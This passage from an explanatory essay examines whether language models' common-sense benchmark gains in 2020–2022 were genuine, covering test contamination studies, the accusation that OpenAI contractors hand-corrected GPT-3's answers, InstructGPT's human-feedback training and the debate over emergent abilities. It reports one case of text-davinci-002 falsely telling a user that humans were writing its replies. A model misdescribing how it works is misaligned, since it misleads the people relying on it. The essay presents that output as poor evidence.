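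A model may have seen a dataset's questions even if the dataset was released after the model's training data was collected. The later GPT-3 models did unusually well on the central-bank dataset, although it came out after their collection dates. Its creators had tested GPT-3 models on it before publishing it, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have used those inputs to update its models.

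They also prompted the models to produce training examples for each task, and could extract more of them from later GPT-3 models. They see this as strong evidence that contamination caused the improvement on those tasks. But their method needs a model that follows instructions, which the original GPT-3 did poorly, so part of the increase may come from later models following instructions better.

One of their older datasets, COPA, does test common sense. It asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, such as whether someone's body cast a shadow because the sun was rising or because the grass was cut. *Task Contamination* (2023), the longer version of the paper, gives few-shot scores for five OpenAI models:

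| Model | Training data collected up to | COPA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | October 2019 | 47% |
| text-davinci-001 | October 2019 | 83% |
| text-davinci-002 | June 2021 | 96% |
| text-davinci-003 | June 2021 | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 97% |

The COPA score rose by 50 points, but 36 of those came between two models whose data ended in the same month, so newer web pages can't explain that part. Examples of the task in the instruction data might, but OpenAI had already reported 92% for GPT-3 in 2020 by comparing the probabilities of the two endings instead of having the model write an answer. Most of the apparent gain therefore reflects how the researchers obtained the answers. COPA dates from 2011, so any of the five models could have trained on it.

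### WinoGrande in other words

If a model has memorised a question's wording, rewording the question should lower its score. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) applied this test to the 1,267 public validation items of WinoGrande. They had five language models rewrite each sentence so that the blank came at the end, then chose the best version of each sentence by hand and corrected 433 of the chosen versions. They also removed 82 items that were already flawed. In a check of 100 reworded sentences, all three annotators accepted 85.

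| Model family | Original wording | Reworded | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 (Meta), 7 to 65 billion parameters | 70–77% | 58–67% | 10–12 |
| Llama 2 (Meta), 7 to 70 billion | 69–78% | 58–70% | 8–11 |
| Gemma 2 (Google), 2 to 27 billion | 66–74% | 56–68% | 6–10 |
| OPT (Meta), 1.3 to 66 billion | 60–69% | 53–58% | 7–12 |
| Pythia (EleutherAI), 1 to 12 billion | 54–63% | 52–53% | 1–11 |

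Every model did worse on the reworded sentences, and some fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing. These drops are weaker evidence of memorisation than they seem, because the largest Pythia model lost 11 points even though the researchers found no complete WinoGrande item in its training data. Pythia was one of two model families whose training data they could check.

A search of Llama 1's training data found 22 of the test items, or 1.7% of the set, each of which appeared once, in an academic paper. The Llama 1 models didn't do significantly better on these items than on the others. Even more convincingly, memorizing these items could explain at most 1.7 of the 10 to 12 points the models lost after the rewording, and only if a model had answered all 22 from memory and then got every reworded version wrong.

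The search covered only complete items, so it could have missed paraphrases. But Gevers and colleagues also labelled and reworded by hand 100 WinoGrande test items whose answers had never been public. Most models lost points on these reworded items too. The researchers concluded that memorisation has little effect on WinoGrande scores, and that models must be relying on something else that rewording removes.

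There is another possible cause, because they changed the scoring along with the wording. Take an invented item based on the trophy and the suitcase. In the original format, the model fills the blank with each candidate and compares how probable the rest of the sentence is. For "trophy", the score is

log P("was too big" | "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because the trophy")

With the blank at the end, the score is instead the probability of the candidate itself:

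log P("trophy" | "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase, and the thing that was too big was the")

Now a model may prefer a word because it is common, short or close to the blank. The original format avoids this because both candidates get the same continuation. Gevers and colleagues think their scoring measures the ability better and suggest it could explain the drop. If it does, *WinoWhat* doesn't show how much models depend on the wording. Rewording the sentences without moving the blank would have separated the two effects.

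Many of the original Winograd schemas, by contrast, did leak. About 58% appear in the training data for Llama 1 and around 30% in the training data for Pythia. In a sample of 100 schemas, rewording lowered the largest Llama 2 model's score by 22 points, compared with 9 on the unpublished WinoGrande items. Memory may account for some of that difference, but it doesn't account for all of the losses from rewording. If a Pythia model had remembered 30% of the schemas and could only guess at those once the wording changed, it would have lost 15 points, but the largest Pythia model lost 30.

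### Questions with the same meaning

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, looked for contamination that word matching can't find. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish, using a program that converts texts with similar meanings to similar lists of numbers. A language model then judged whether the closest matches were equivalent to test questions. They call an equivalent text a semantic duplicate, and the presence of such duplicates in training data soft contamination.

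They examined about 1% of the main training data and all the data for later stages. Every test question in MBPP, a set of simple programming problems, had at least one semantic duplicate in that data, as did 76% of the questions in a harder set of programming problems.

To measure the effect, they trained Olmo 3 on versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles. They hadn't found MuSR in the model's original training data. The model's score on the other half, which it had never seen, rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Its score on a different benchmark of similar detective puzzles stayed at about 28%, so the improvement didn't noticeably carry over.

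A smaller share of duplicates also raised scores. The researchers took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR questions. Olmo 3 then scored 17 points higher on those questions, and 11 points higher on unseen ones, than a model trained on the clean examples. Two Qwen models gained 10 and 11 points on the unseen questions.

Keeping the test questions secret, a common defence of benchmark scores, doesn't prove that an improvement is general. GPT-4 couldn't have recalled the answers to HellaSwag's private questions, on which it scored 95.3%, but it could have become good at HellaSwag by training on other questions of the same kind. To call an improvement general, testers need a different test of the same ability, preferably one written independently and in a different format.

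When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of MBPP, its score on another programming benchmark rose from 55% to 67%, so not all such gains are narrow. They warn against reading their results as proof that progress is illusory. Their main experiments concern programming and puzzles, and they based the weaker dose on how often duplicates of simple programming problems turn up. That rate may not hold for common-sense questions.

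In tests of common sense, soft contamination is hard to separate from ordinary learning. "A toaster weighs more than a pencil" is a semantic duplicate of the test question. A shop listing that gives a toaster's weight as 1.5 kg is not, but a model could combine it with the weight of a pencil to get the same answer. Unlike a puzzle, which is supposed to be new to the person solving it, common sense consists largely of facts that people have met many times. A model that learned about weights from shop listings has learned what the question asks about. This is a problem if the model can answer only when the question takes the same form as the text it learned from.

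### Accidental leaks and deliberate training

None of these methods can distinguish deliberate cheating from an accident, because both would leave the same evidence. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of 70% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo's data for reinforcement learning. Olmo's developers had tried to remove test questions, and they reported scores on ZebraLogic.

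Some developers openly train models on benchmark material. Many benchmarks come with a separate training set for this purpose, and using it is legitimate as long as developers disclose it and keep the test questions out. FLAN's developers turned dozens of existing datasets into instructions and tested the model on types of task they had held back. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024), which collects reports of contamination from researchers, lists PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande under FLAN. Anyone who trains a new model on the FLAN data can't treat those benchmarks as unfamiliar to it.

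OpenAI similarly disclosed that it added part of the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM-8K and MATH, to GPT-4's training data to improve the model's mathematical reasoning. It advised readers to treat the GSM-8K score as falling between a true few-shot result and the result of training for that benchmark. The GPT-4 report mentions no such step for common-sense benchmarks, and OpenAI's decision to keep HellaSwag's public questions out of training suggests that it took none.

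For 2022, there is evidence that test questions leaked into training data by accident and that models were openly trained on related tasks. These studies found no evidence that OpenAI deliberately trained a model on common-sense test questions, but they can't rule it out, because OpenAI hasn't published the training data for text-davinci-002 or ChatGPT. The accusation that OpenAI had workers correct answers to publicised questions is separate, because those corrections could be based on users' prompts rather than a benchmark.

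### Questions that appear on no web page

Contamination is most plausible for the questions GPT-3 famously got wrong. Lacker's transcript and Marcus and Davis's tests came out in mid-2020, too late to be in GPT-3's training data, but the data for text-davinci-002 ran until June 2021 and could have included both.

Yet text-davinci-002 scored only slightly higher than GPT-3 on the critics' list, so if it trained on those prompts, it gained little from them. The list mostly records bad continuations and explains what is wrong with them, so a model that copied it would repeat many of the errors. GPT-4's perfect score on 15 of the published prompts is harder to interpret, because people may have posted better answers by then.

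Memory of particular questions can't explain good answers to comparisons a tester has just invented. A thousand household objects make 499,500 pairs, and there are several properties to compare and many ways to word each question. Web pages can cover only a small part of these questions. A model could answer them all by learning the rough weight, size and length of each object, which is the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

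Collier and colleagues came close to such a test with ART, whose questions they had searched for on the web. They could have missed paraphrases, but they would have had to miss many to explain ChatGPT's lead of 29 questions over text-davinci-002.

Even when the test questions were newly invented, models may have improved because they had been trained on the same kind of task. A model trained on thousands of quizzes will learn to name one of the two objects, or to begin with a correct yes or no, whichever objects the tester chooses. This training would make its answers more useful without teaching it much about the sizes of objects. The results in POSQA roughly fit this pattern, since GPT-3.5 Turbo gained far more on yes-or-no questions than on the others.

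## Were human workers supplying the answers?

On 3 January 2022 the economist Gary Smith published an article mocking GPT-3's answers to everyday questions. In *Chatbots*, Smith (2022) describes asking it four times whether he could safely walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. The first reply was that there was nothing to worry about because "the spiral stairs curve outwards", the second was a question about whether he had a TV, the third was no, and the fourth was yes. He also asked eight times why the number of times Donald Trump tweets the word "great" is correlated with the temperature in Pyongyang three days later. One answer was about North Korea's foreign trade and another about the prices of corn and krill.

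When Smith repeated both questions on 18 March, he got sensible, consistent answers. GPT-3 twice advised against the stairs, and it now said there was no known reason for the correlation. His article had been online for more than ten weeks by then, so a newer model might have trained on it. But Smith suspected that people were writing the answers.

### The accusation and the denial

A few days earlier, a student had sent Smith an OpenAI document that mentioned "a team of about 40 contractors". In *The AI Illusion*, published that month by Mind Matters, Smith concluded that "OpenAI evidently employs 40 humans to clean up GPT-3's answers manually". He also retried two of Marcus and Davis's prompts from 2020. In the story about lemonade stirred with a cigarette, GPT-3 now wrote that the cigarette made the lemonade taste even worse. It had previously brought up the Cremation Association of North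 America. Smith thought that GPT-3 had trained on these prompts or, "more likely, the human labelers hand-coded good answers".

He then made up new questions. When he asked whether it is easier to catch a banana or an angry cat, GPT-3 chose the banana because bananas are smaller than cats. When he asked about a box and an angry cat, it chose the box because boxes are larger than cats. Smith told one of his sons that the workers would probably fix these answers soon. The next day GPT-3 gave better reasons: an angry cat is more agile than a banana, and a box doesn't move.

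GPT-3 gave evasive answers to five other questions on 18 March and direct ones on 19 March. When Smith first asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, it replied that there was no definitive answer, but a day later it recommended the match. He then asked about a box or a match, and GPT-3 gave the evasive answer again. Smith took this as confirmation that the workers had corrected only the exact questions he had asked.

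Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, repeated the accusation on his blog later in March. In the post's original title, he described OpenAI as "hiring an army of humans to fix GPT's bad answers". Katyanna Quach, a reporter for the technology news site The Register, looked into it, and a company spokesperson told her that "OpenAI does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Gelman added the denial to his post, called the post misleading and gave it a milder title beginning "Interesting questions involving the mix of humans and computer algorithms". Smith wrote in the comments that he had been mistaken, but he still couldn't explain why the answers had changed overnight.

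The accusation conflated three things that workers might have done. They might have edited answers while users waited (live editing). They might have written better answers to questions that critics had publicised as failures, for OpenAI to add to the training data (patching). Or they might have produced examples and ratings that taught the model to answer questions better in general. The spokesperson's statement rules out only live editing. It doesn't cover the training data, for which OpenAI openly used human work.

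### What the contractors did

OpenAI had publicly described this work before Smith's March article. On 27 January, Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reported that people had annotated and rated the models' responses. It quoted Jan Leike, one of the project's leaders, as saying that to get what humans want, "[you] have to get humans in the system".

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give the full account in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired the contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and used their work in the first two of three training steps.

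| Training step | What the contractors did | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Wrote a good answer to each prompt | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Reward model | Ranked 4 to 9 answers to each prompt | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

In the first step, GPT-3 learned to imitate the written answers. The contractors thought up fewer separate tasks than the total of 12,725, because OpenAI built several training examples from some of their instructions.

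In the second step, a smaller model learned to predict the rankings. This reward model gives each answer a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that they fit the contractors' choices according to

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If one answer scores 2 and another scores 1, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers the first is about 73%. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so the 33,207 prompts gave the reward model between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons to learn from.

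In the third step, the language model answered 31,144 further prompts, and the reward model scored the answers in place of a person. Training then raised the value of

r(answer) − β × log [ P(answer | prompt) / P₀(answer | prompt) ]

where P is the probability that the model now gives to the answer, P₀ is the probability it gave after the first step, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting away from the earlier model. Without the penalty, the model could learn to produce strange text that happens to get a high score.

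Contractors did not rank the answers in this last step, so the method works only if the reward model has learned preferences that carry over to new questions. Once training is over, the contractors play no part in answering questions, but their work has changed the model's parameters, which affect all its replies.

Smith probably used text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 in March, and OpenAI trained both without reinforcement learning. According to the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* and its comments, OpenAI instead trained them to imitate answers that people had written and answers from earlier models that people had rated 7 out of 7. So human-written answers played a large part in training these models, although nobody was writing replies to users.

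### Two new models in seven weeks

OpenAI replaced the model behind its service twice between Smith's first article and his last test. On 27 January, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that the InstructGPT models were now the default. *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities* then told developers that OpenAI was rolling out new versions of GPT-3, including text-davinci-002. A forum post, *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3*, dates that release to 15 March, three days before Smith's retest.

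Switching to a new default model can change the answers to thousands of questions at once without anyone looking at them. The new model has different parameters, so it assigns different probabilities to every possible reply. To a user who doesn't notice the new model name in the settings, it looks as if someone has corrected the answers on his list.

The two replacements fit the two changes that Smith saw. He got his January answers before the InstructGPT models became the default. A commenter on Gelman's blog reran Smith's March questions and found that the answers from 18 March matched text-davinci-001, while those from 19 March matched text-davinci-002. This is a reconstruction, because Smith didn't record which version he was using on either day, but a gradual rollout could easily have reached him on the 19th.

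Other commenters thought the improvement Smith saw was due to chance. One asked the campfire question several times and got replies ranging from "A match" to advice that either a match or a bat would do. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, though. If GPT-3 answered each of Smith's seven new questions well half the time, and he chose them because it had answered badly on 18 March, the probability that it would answer all seven well the next day would be (1/2)⁷, or less than 1%. Smith also said that he repeatedly got the same answer within each day. A switch between two models that rarely vary their answers would explain both observations.

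Smith thought that GPT-3 gave evasive answers because it now had instructions to give "generic blah answers" when uncertain and then alert the workers. But Ouyang and colleagues had described the same evasiveness about two weeks earlier. When they asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. They suspected that this happened partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what can be known. If so, the contractors did influence the answers Smith got on 18 March, but they accidentally made them worse.

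### People at the keyboard

Live editing has the least evidence behind it. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI handled far too many requests for a team of 40 to edit the replies. The Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying the models, could also show the probability of each token in a reply. If people had been typing the replies, OpenAI would have had to invent those probabilities.

The only direct testimony that people were editing answers live was GPT-3's own output. In April, Mind Matters' *Soylent AI is…people!* described a long conversation in which the engineer Eric Holloway asked text-davinci-002 whether an AI or humans were answering him. The model's answer was that humans were. When he asked how they could answer so quickly, its answer was that they used pre-written responses. Holloway concluded that GPT-3 was "actually a group of people adjusting algorithmically-generated text".

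This is poor evidence, because what a model writes about itself doesn't show how it works. Once the conversation contained a statement that humans were answering, GPT-3 became more likely to write similar replies. The transcript also contains replies that a person would be unlikely to give. GPT-3 wrote that it would immediately stop calling itself "we", in a sentence that began with "we". In one place it wrote both the next question and its answer, twice in a row. A program that predicts how a dialogue will continue could easily write both sides, though Holloway supposed that the workers had interjected.

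### Were the publicised failures in the training data?

Patching is harder to dismiss, because it could have happened without a secret team. Smith typed his questions into OpenAI's system, and OpenAI trained on prompts that people had typed into the Playground. Ouyang and colleagues took about 80% of the prompts for their reward model from users. They showed users a warning about this whenever they switched to an InstructGPT model, and they limited how many prompts they took from any one person. A critic's questions could still have been in the training data.

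If one of Smith's questions had reached the contractors, the model might have memorized the answer. The first training step went through the demonstrations 16 times, which gives a model many chances to learn a particular reply. The writer Gwern, who joined the discussion on Gelman's blog, added that a model's parameters could change while its name stayed the same, and that OpenAI told users it might use their data to improve its models. He could imagine the company running this kind of training weekly or even daily, and saw nothing wrong with it using users' reports to do so.

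On LessWrong, one commenter compared patching to a parent explaining the right answer to a child, who then gives it the next day. Nobody would say the parent was secretly speaking for the child. Another replied that the comparison missed the problem for testers, because if the public version of a model learns from the questions people ask it, its later answers to those questions no longer show how it handles new ones.

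The dates are evidence against patching in Smith's case. He first asked about the banana and the angry cat on 18 March. If the better answer came from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had released on 15 March, it can't have come from an overnight correction unless OpenAI changed that model without announcing it. The evidence is less clear for the questions Smith published on 3 January. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* quotes a note in OpenAI's January announcement that the deployed models used the same human feedback data as the models in the paper. That would have left little time to add those questions to the data. But the announcement came out before text-davinci-002, so the note may not cover everything in that model's training.

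One of the corrections also failed to last. GPT-3's answer on 19 March was that Smith should not use random numbers to grade his students. Its answer on 28 March was that no single answer fits all situations and that he should use his best judgement. A worker who had corrected the answer would have had no reason to undo the correction nine days later, but a different setting or model version could easily have changed it.

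OpenAI also left much better-known failures in place. That June, text-davinci-002 still did little better than GPT-3 on Marcus and Davis's list. If OpenAI had been quietly correcting its critics' examples, it would surely have started with those.

Scott Alexander tested for patching directly. When he retried Marcus's published prompts, he also gave the model a similar example for each one, to see whether OpenAI had added the originals by hand. He reported in Astral Codex Ten that "they didn't". This is the right kind of check, because a patched model should fail on the similar example. But Alexander didn't publish most of these examples or the model's answers to them, so readers can't check most of his results.

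A LessWrong commenter tried the same approach on one of Smith's questions and came to the opposite conclusion, that people had supplied some of the answers outright. GPT-3 had answered Smith that grape juice doesn't taste better with sour milk, and the commenter got exactly the same answer many times, even at the highest temperature. GPT-3 also correctly rejected sour cream in grape juice. But its response about sour cream in wine was that there was no definitive answer, and when the commenter reworded the original question, it answered that sour milk could make "a tart and refreshing drink". The commenter based the conclusion on this failure of the correction to generalise.

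That inference is too quick, as was Smith's from the box and the match. Unpatched language models also answer one version of a question correctly and fail on another, as RoBERTa-Large did with the nail and the pen. A failed variant is evidence of patching only if the model does worse on variants than it would have without the patch, and neither Smith nor the commenter could measure that.

### A better way of answering

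There is much better evidence that the contractors' work improved answers in general. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from users whose data they had kept out of training. Contractors preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt with worked examples. A second group of workers, who hadn't produced any training data, had similar preferences. Supplying answers to particular questions couldn't have produced these results unless the new users had asked mostly the same questions.

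These figures measure which answer people liked, and people may like a fluent answer that is wrong. A more relevant result comes from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people or models may answer by repeating common falsehoods. Its developers chose some of the questions because GPT-3 had failed them. If OpenAI had corrected known failures one by one, InstructGPT should have improved mainly on those. Its improvement on the other questions was only a couple of percentage points smaller. Both sets of questions were public, so the comparison doesn't rule out training on the whole benchmark, but it is evidence against a policy of fixing embarrassing answers.

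The training also carried over to tasks that the contractors had rarely worked on. More than 96% of the data was in English, but InstructGPT began to write a story when it was asked in French for a short one about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded to the same prompt with more requests for stories. Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompt to illustrate the point and didn't measure how often this worked. They also noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English to requests in other languages.

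GPT-3's reply in French shows that the contractors were correcting its tendency to continue a request as text instead of answering it. A list of story ideas is a reasonable continuation if the request comes from a web page of writing exercises. Leike gave Axios a similar example. Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might explain the theory of gravity, because it is predicting what sort of page the request came from. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

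Little of this work consisted of supplying common-sense facts. Only about 12% of the users' prompts in the ranking data, or roughly 3,300 on all subjects, were open questions, the category that would include Smith's. Nearly half asked the model to write something, such as a story or an advertisement. The reinforcement learning lowered scores on HellaSwag at first, and OpenAI had to mix ordinary text back into the training to recover them. A few thousand rated answers can't have covered all the everyday questions that people went on to ask, though this doesn't settle whether the training added knowledge or only brought out what GPT-3 had already learned.

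### How to test for patching

Gelman suggested that OpenAI could publish a log of changes to its models and a list of any questions it had corrected by hand. OpenAI would have had to cooperate, and outsiders would have had to trust that the list was complete. Outsiders could have settled most of the matter themselves by testing fixed model versions on unpublished variants of the publicised questions.

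A tester would write a variant of each question, about as hard as the original, and keep the variants private. Both the old and the new version of the model would then answer all the questions, several times each and at the same settings. Any general improvement should raise the scores on both sets, so what patching added is

patching effect = (gain on publicised questions) − (gain on variants)

In an invented example, the old model answers 30% of both sets correctly:

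| | Old model | New model, if patched | New model, if generally better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicised questions | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| Unpublished variants | 30% | 35% | 75% |
| Patching effect | | 45 points | 5 points |

The new model scores 80% on the publicised questions whether its improvement is real or human workers supplied the answers, so retesting only those questions, as Smith mostly did, couldn't distinguish the two cases. Rerunning the old model also matters because some of the publicised failures may have been bad luck.

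The variants would be useful for only one test, because typing them into the Playground could add them to OpenAI's next set of training data. But one test would have been enough, and in March 2022 OpenAI still let anyone use the older versions of GPT-3 for comparison.

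## Did the ability appear suddenly, or had scoring and prompting hidden it?

Some researchers in 2022 thought language models gain abilities in jumps as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. Scores stay near chance until models reach a certain size and then rise well above chance, so nobody can predict the rise from the smaller models' scores. If common sense emerged like this, GPT-3's mistakes in 2020 would have been a poor guide to what the next model could do.

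### Jumps in BIG-bench

Much of the evidence came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that OpenAI later found in GPT-4's training data. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that BIG-bench's developers proposed two measures, linearity for steady gains and breakthroughness for sudden ones. According to Mind Matters' *How Well Do Researchers Say Chatbots and Other AI Really Perform?*, the tasks with steady gains mostly tested knowledge already in the training data. The breakthrough tasks mostly required a model to combine two skills or follow several steps. A comparison question could belong to either group, since answering it requires recalling two facts and comparing them.

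Two of Wei's team sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand:

| How scores changed with model size | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 58 | Cause and effect |
| Near chance until the largest GPT-3 or LaMDA (an earlier Google model) | 25 | Physical intuition, Social IQa, StrategyQA |
| Near chance until PaLM | 42 | Odd one out, causal judgment |
| Near chance for every model | 45 | Com2Sense |
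| Some other pattern, or too little data | 40 | |

Everyday reasoning appears in each of the first four rows, so these results don't point to a single model size at which common sense emerges. The sorting also depends on how testers present a task. Social IQa counts as emergent here, but *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* reports that the smallest relative of Gopher scored 42% on it in zero-shot tests, compared with 33% for guessing. Gopher, with thousands of times as many parameters, scored only 50%.

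PaLM's improvement looks much less sudden in its overall results than in the table. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, averaged its scores over 58 BIG-bench tasks and found that the average rose in a straight line against the logarithm of model size. The largest version also did better than the average person. The average can rise smoothly even if scores on single tasks jump suddenly. For example, if ten tasks each jump from 0% to 100%, each at a different model size, the average rises by only 10 points at each of those sizes.

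Size wasn't the only cause of these jumps. On 14 of the 42 tasks in PaLM's row, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA, with more than twice as many parameters, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

For a common-sense task in numbers, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give few-shot scores on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among five options scores 20%:

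| Models | 7 to 8 billion parameters | 62 to 68 billion | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 20% | 65% | 78% (540 billion) |
| LaMDA | 19% | 37% | 54% (137 billion) |
| InstructGPT models | 19% | not tested | 80% (text-davinci-002) |

PaLM's accuracy rose from chance to 65% between one model size and the next. But the larger model had almost eight times as many parameters, and Google had no PaLM model in between. UL2, a different model with 20 billion parameters, scored 34%, so a finer range of sizes might have shown a gradual rise. RoBERTa-Large, a far smaller model from 2019, scored 74% after Branco and colleagues trained it on this benchmark. This shows that a model doesn't have to be large to answer the questions, though it may need to be large to do so with few-shot prompting.

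### When every token has to be right

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected that many of the jumps came from the scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim that nonlinear or discontinuous measures make abilities seem emergent, while linear or continuous ones show smooth, predictable gains.

Suppose that an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

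P(whole answer right) = p⁵

| Accuracy per token | Score on whole answers |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.65 | 0.12 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 |

Accuracy per token rises by the same amount at every step, but most of the gain in the score comes in the last step, when accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95 and the score rises from 0.33 to 0.77. Long sums work like this because one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the model had suddenly learned to add.

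According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous measures and got mostly smooth curves, though they granted that some real jumps could exist. A year before them, Wei and colleagues had also considered whether scoring made gradual improvement look sudden, and found this explanation incomplete. On three tasks that require a written answer, the jumps remained when they used scores that give partial credit. They also noted that jumps occur on multiple-choice tasks, where no answer is partly correct.

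### A comparison turns on one choice

The five-token calculation doesn't apply to the question about the toaster and the pencil, because only one word of the answer is really in doubt. In 2020, GPT-3 answered with a whole sentence, "A pencil is heavier than a toaster", but once it had written "pencil", the other words followed almost automatically. If the deciding word has a probability of 0.55 and four others have 0.99 each, the whole answer has a probability of 0.55 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.53, only slightly lower than that of the deciding word alone.

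Scoring can still turn a small change into a large one. If the probability of "toaster" rises from 0.45 to 0.55, the answer at temperature 0 flips from wrong to right, and the score on that question goes from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case. A hidden quantity z rises gradually with the size of the model, s, and the benchmark records only whether z has passed a threshold τ:

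z = a log s + b

score = 1 if z > τ, and 0 otherwise

In a comparison with two possible answers, z is the probability of the right object and the threshold τ is 0.5. Crossing this threshold is a good explanation of how one famous question can go from wrong to right between two similar models. It is a much weaker explanation of a jump on a whole benchmark, because different questions usually cross the threshold at different times.

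On two invented benchmarks, the average probability of the right answer rises from 0.45 to 0.55. On the first, every question starts at 0.45 and ends at 0.55, so accuracy rises from 0% to 100%. On the second, the probabilities start out spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.85 and each rises by 0.10, so accuracy rises from 44% to 56%. The second benchmark is more realistic because real questions vary in difficulty.

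Accuracy on thousands of comparisons can therefore jump only if the model really changes a lot or if something affects nearly all the questions at once. This could be a habit such as answering "no" to everything, which kept GPT-3 Davinci near 50% on POSQA's yes-or-no questions. It could also be a failure to give usable answers. In Wei and colleagues' chain-of-thought paper, an InstructGPT model with 6.7 billion parameters scored 0% when asked whether sentences about sport were plausible, and text-davinci-002 scored 70%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the smaller model almost certainly wasn't replying in the expected form. Measured from the guessing rate, the gain is about 20 points instead of 70. The LaMDA models, which did reply in that form, rose gradually from 50% to 60% as they grew.

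Continuous scores can mislead too. Wei and colleagues measured LaMDA's loss, the average of −log P(right answer), on six tasks where its accuracy had jumped. The loss improved even among the small models whose accuracy was stuck near chance. But loss can improve without a model getting better at choosing the right answer, so this may not be hidden progress.

In a made-up example, a small model answers two questions and gives the right option a probability of 0.999 on one and 0.001 on the other. A larger model gives 0.6 and 0.4. Each model gets one question right, but the larger model's average loss is 0.71, compared with 3.45 for the small one, because it is less confident when it is wrong. Wei and colleagues found something similar on their three multiple-choice tasks. Larger models gave less extreme probabilities, which lowered the average loss for both right and wrong options, and accuracy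 rose sharply only when the two averages separated.

### A threshold in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied to Schaeffer and colleagues in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, tested them repeatedly during training, and compared their test scores with their training loss, the average of −log P(next token) over the training text. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to giving the right next token a typical probability of e^(−2.2), or about 11%. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

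On four of the 12 tests, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb. Two of these tests consist of exam questions, in English (MMLU) and Chinese (C-Eval), and the other two consist of math word problems.

To answer the objection about scoring, Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with continuous measures. One was the probability of the correct option. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so that lower is better. A model that knows nothing can give each of four options 25%, which yields

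(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

Before the loss reached 2.2, the Brier score improved only towards 0.75, the score for giving every option equal probability. The probability the models gave the correct option stayed flat until then. Du and colleagues concluded that the tipping point remains even with continuous measures.

This is good evidence that some abilities have real thresholds, but not that common sense does. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the models improved smoothly from the start of training. Du and colleagues suspect that these tests are simply easier than exams and word problems. They also warn that losses aren't comparable between models trained on different text, so the figure of 2.2 can't be applied to GPT-3.

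Luck may account for some apparent jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained from different random starting points to add numbers. Their results fell into separate clusters, even when measured with a continuous score. Developers rarely train a model as large as GPT-3 more than once, so a jump between two sizes could partly reflect which cluster each model landed in. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

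### Prompts that changed GPT-3's answers

If GPT-3 could already do some of what critics said it couldn't, better prompts should have shown this without new training. Lacker linked to a 2020 demonstration by Nick Cammarata of a prompt that let GPT-3 handle nonsense questions, and to prompts from Gwern that got it to express uncertainty and keep track of a sequence of operations. These were three of the weaknesses Lacker had found, and he expected large improvements once people spent time adapting the prompt to the task.

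Cammarata's demonstration matters because it changed only the prompt and left GPT-3's parameters the same. But rejecting nonsense is an achievement only if the model still answers sensible questions. On a test that is half nonsense, a model that rejects everything or nothing scores at most 50%. Lacker gave no success rate for either kind of question, so the demonstration is evidence that GPT-3 could reject nonsense but doesn't show that it did so reliably.

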